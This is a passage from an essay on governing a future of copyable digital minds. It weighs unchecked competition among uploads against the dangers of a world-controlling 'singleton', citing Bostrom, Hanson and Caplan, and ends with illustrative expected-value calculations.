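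Wild nature may be the nearest comparison to a competitive world of digital minds. It is beautiful and varied, but it contains much hunger and pain, and people disagree about whether it is good on the whole. A competitive world of digital minds might be no worse, or it might be much worse, and those who allowed it to develop might not be able to reverse it. The risk seems too great to accept without first learning far more about consciousness and what competition does to minds, even for someone who thinks Hanson may well be right.

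### The dangers of central control

One alternative is to limit competition, but a power able to do this everywhere would also be dangerous. Bostrom acknowledges that such a power, which he calls a singleton, could increase the risk of a permanent global oppressive regime.

Assadi quotes Caplan's essay *The Totalitarian Threat* on why such a regime might last. Its rulers would see no better way of life outside it, and would have no rivals to overtake them if the economy stagnated. Stagnation could even help them stay in power, because it is easier to forbid all change than to work out which changes are dangerous. Assadi also cites Hanson's milder worry about what he calls rot. Firms, legal systems and software all seem to decay with age, and a world government would have no competitor to keep it from doing the same.

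Strictly enforcing limits on copying would require especially intrusive powers. A government would have to find minds running secretly on anyone's computers, and the same search would find dissidents. It would also have to decide what to do with illegal copies, who would presumably want to go on living.

Bostrom replies that a singleton could be a minimal institution that leaves most of its citizens' lives alone. It could allow new ways of life and intervene only if they threatened its constitution. But with fast copying, it might have only months to act, so even a singleton with very few laws would need constant surveillance.

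A singleton might also preserve its founders' mistakes. Assadi quotes John Adams, who wrote in 1787 that American institutions might last for thousands of years and that a wrong start could hardly ever be corrected. The constitution drafted that year protected slavery, and it took a civil war to remove that protection. The founders of a singleton would have to decide which minds count as conscious and which lives are worth living, probably before anyone understood either question well. If they wrongly decided that a kind of mind felt nothing, nobody outside the singleton could defend it.

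Hanson thinks that tight control over digital minds looks "a lot like slavery", particularly if its purpose is to keep them obedient to humans and stop their culture from changing. In 1994 he also thought that it could lead to violence. He argued that short people don't kill tall people partly because some of their best friends are tall, and partly because another group, such as blond people, might be next. These restraints are weaker between groups that live apart, or when one group enslaves the other. He therefore wanted uploads to live, work and trade among ordinary people, and warned against heavy special taxes on them. He preferred a tax on copying to a ban, but even that tax would take from the relatively poor and give to the relatively rich, if one counts each copy separately.

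### Smaller remedies and the odds of success

Less ambitious rules might avoid some of these dangers. A participant in *Superintelligence 18* proposed treating each lineage as one "citizen unit", with a fixed number of votes and a fixed basic income, however many copies it made. A lineage that made a million copies would have to divide its income among them, so it couldn't live at other lineages' expense. Free copiers would still make up most of the population, and most of them might still be poor, but restrained lineages could live comfortably.

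Other participants found weaknesses in the plan. If the law let a lineage delete its own members, it would be hard to protect them from abuse. If the law let members leave and found new units, copying would create new claims on the common income. Somebody would also have to stop more productive units from taking what the others owned. One participant pointed out that this assumed a monopoly on force, which again comes close to a singleton. Assadi suggests that coordination between separate powers may be more promising than a world government. Coordination would concentrate less power, though strong powers might find it easier to leave.

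Prevention may also be impossible. Assadi measures the tractability of value erosion by how much the best achievable effort would reduce its probability. He notes that if competition matters more in history than deliberate choice, we should also doubt that we can choose to stop competition. Suppose a campaign for world government cuts the chance of value erosion from 60% to 58% but raises the chance of permanent tyranny from 2% to 6%. The campaign would do more harm than good unless value erosion were at least twice as bad as tyranny.

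If limits on copying could work, the decision to impose them would depend heavily on how good the competitive world would be. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a future with well-run limits is worth 100 and a future of permanent tyranny is worth −50. If a future with free copying is worth 20, limits are the better bet as long as their chance of ending in tyranny is below 53%. If it is worth 60, because Hanson is largely right about its inhabitants, that chance has to be below 27%. If it is worth −20, because most of the workers suffer, the chance can be almost 80%.
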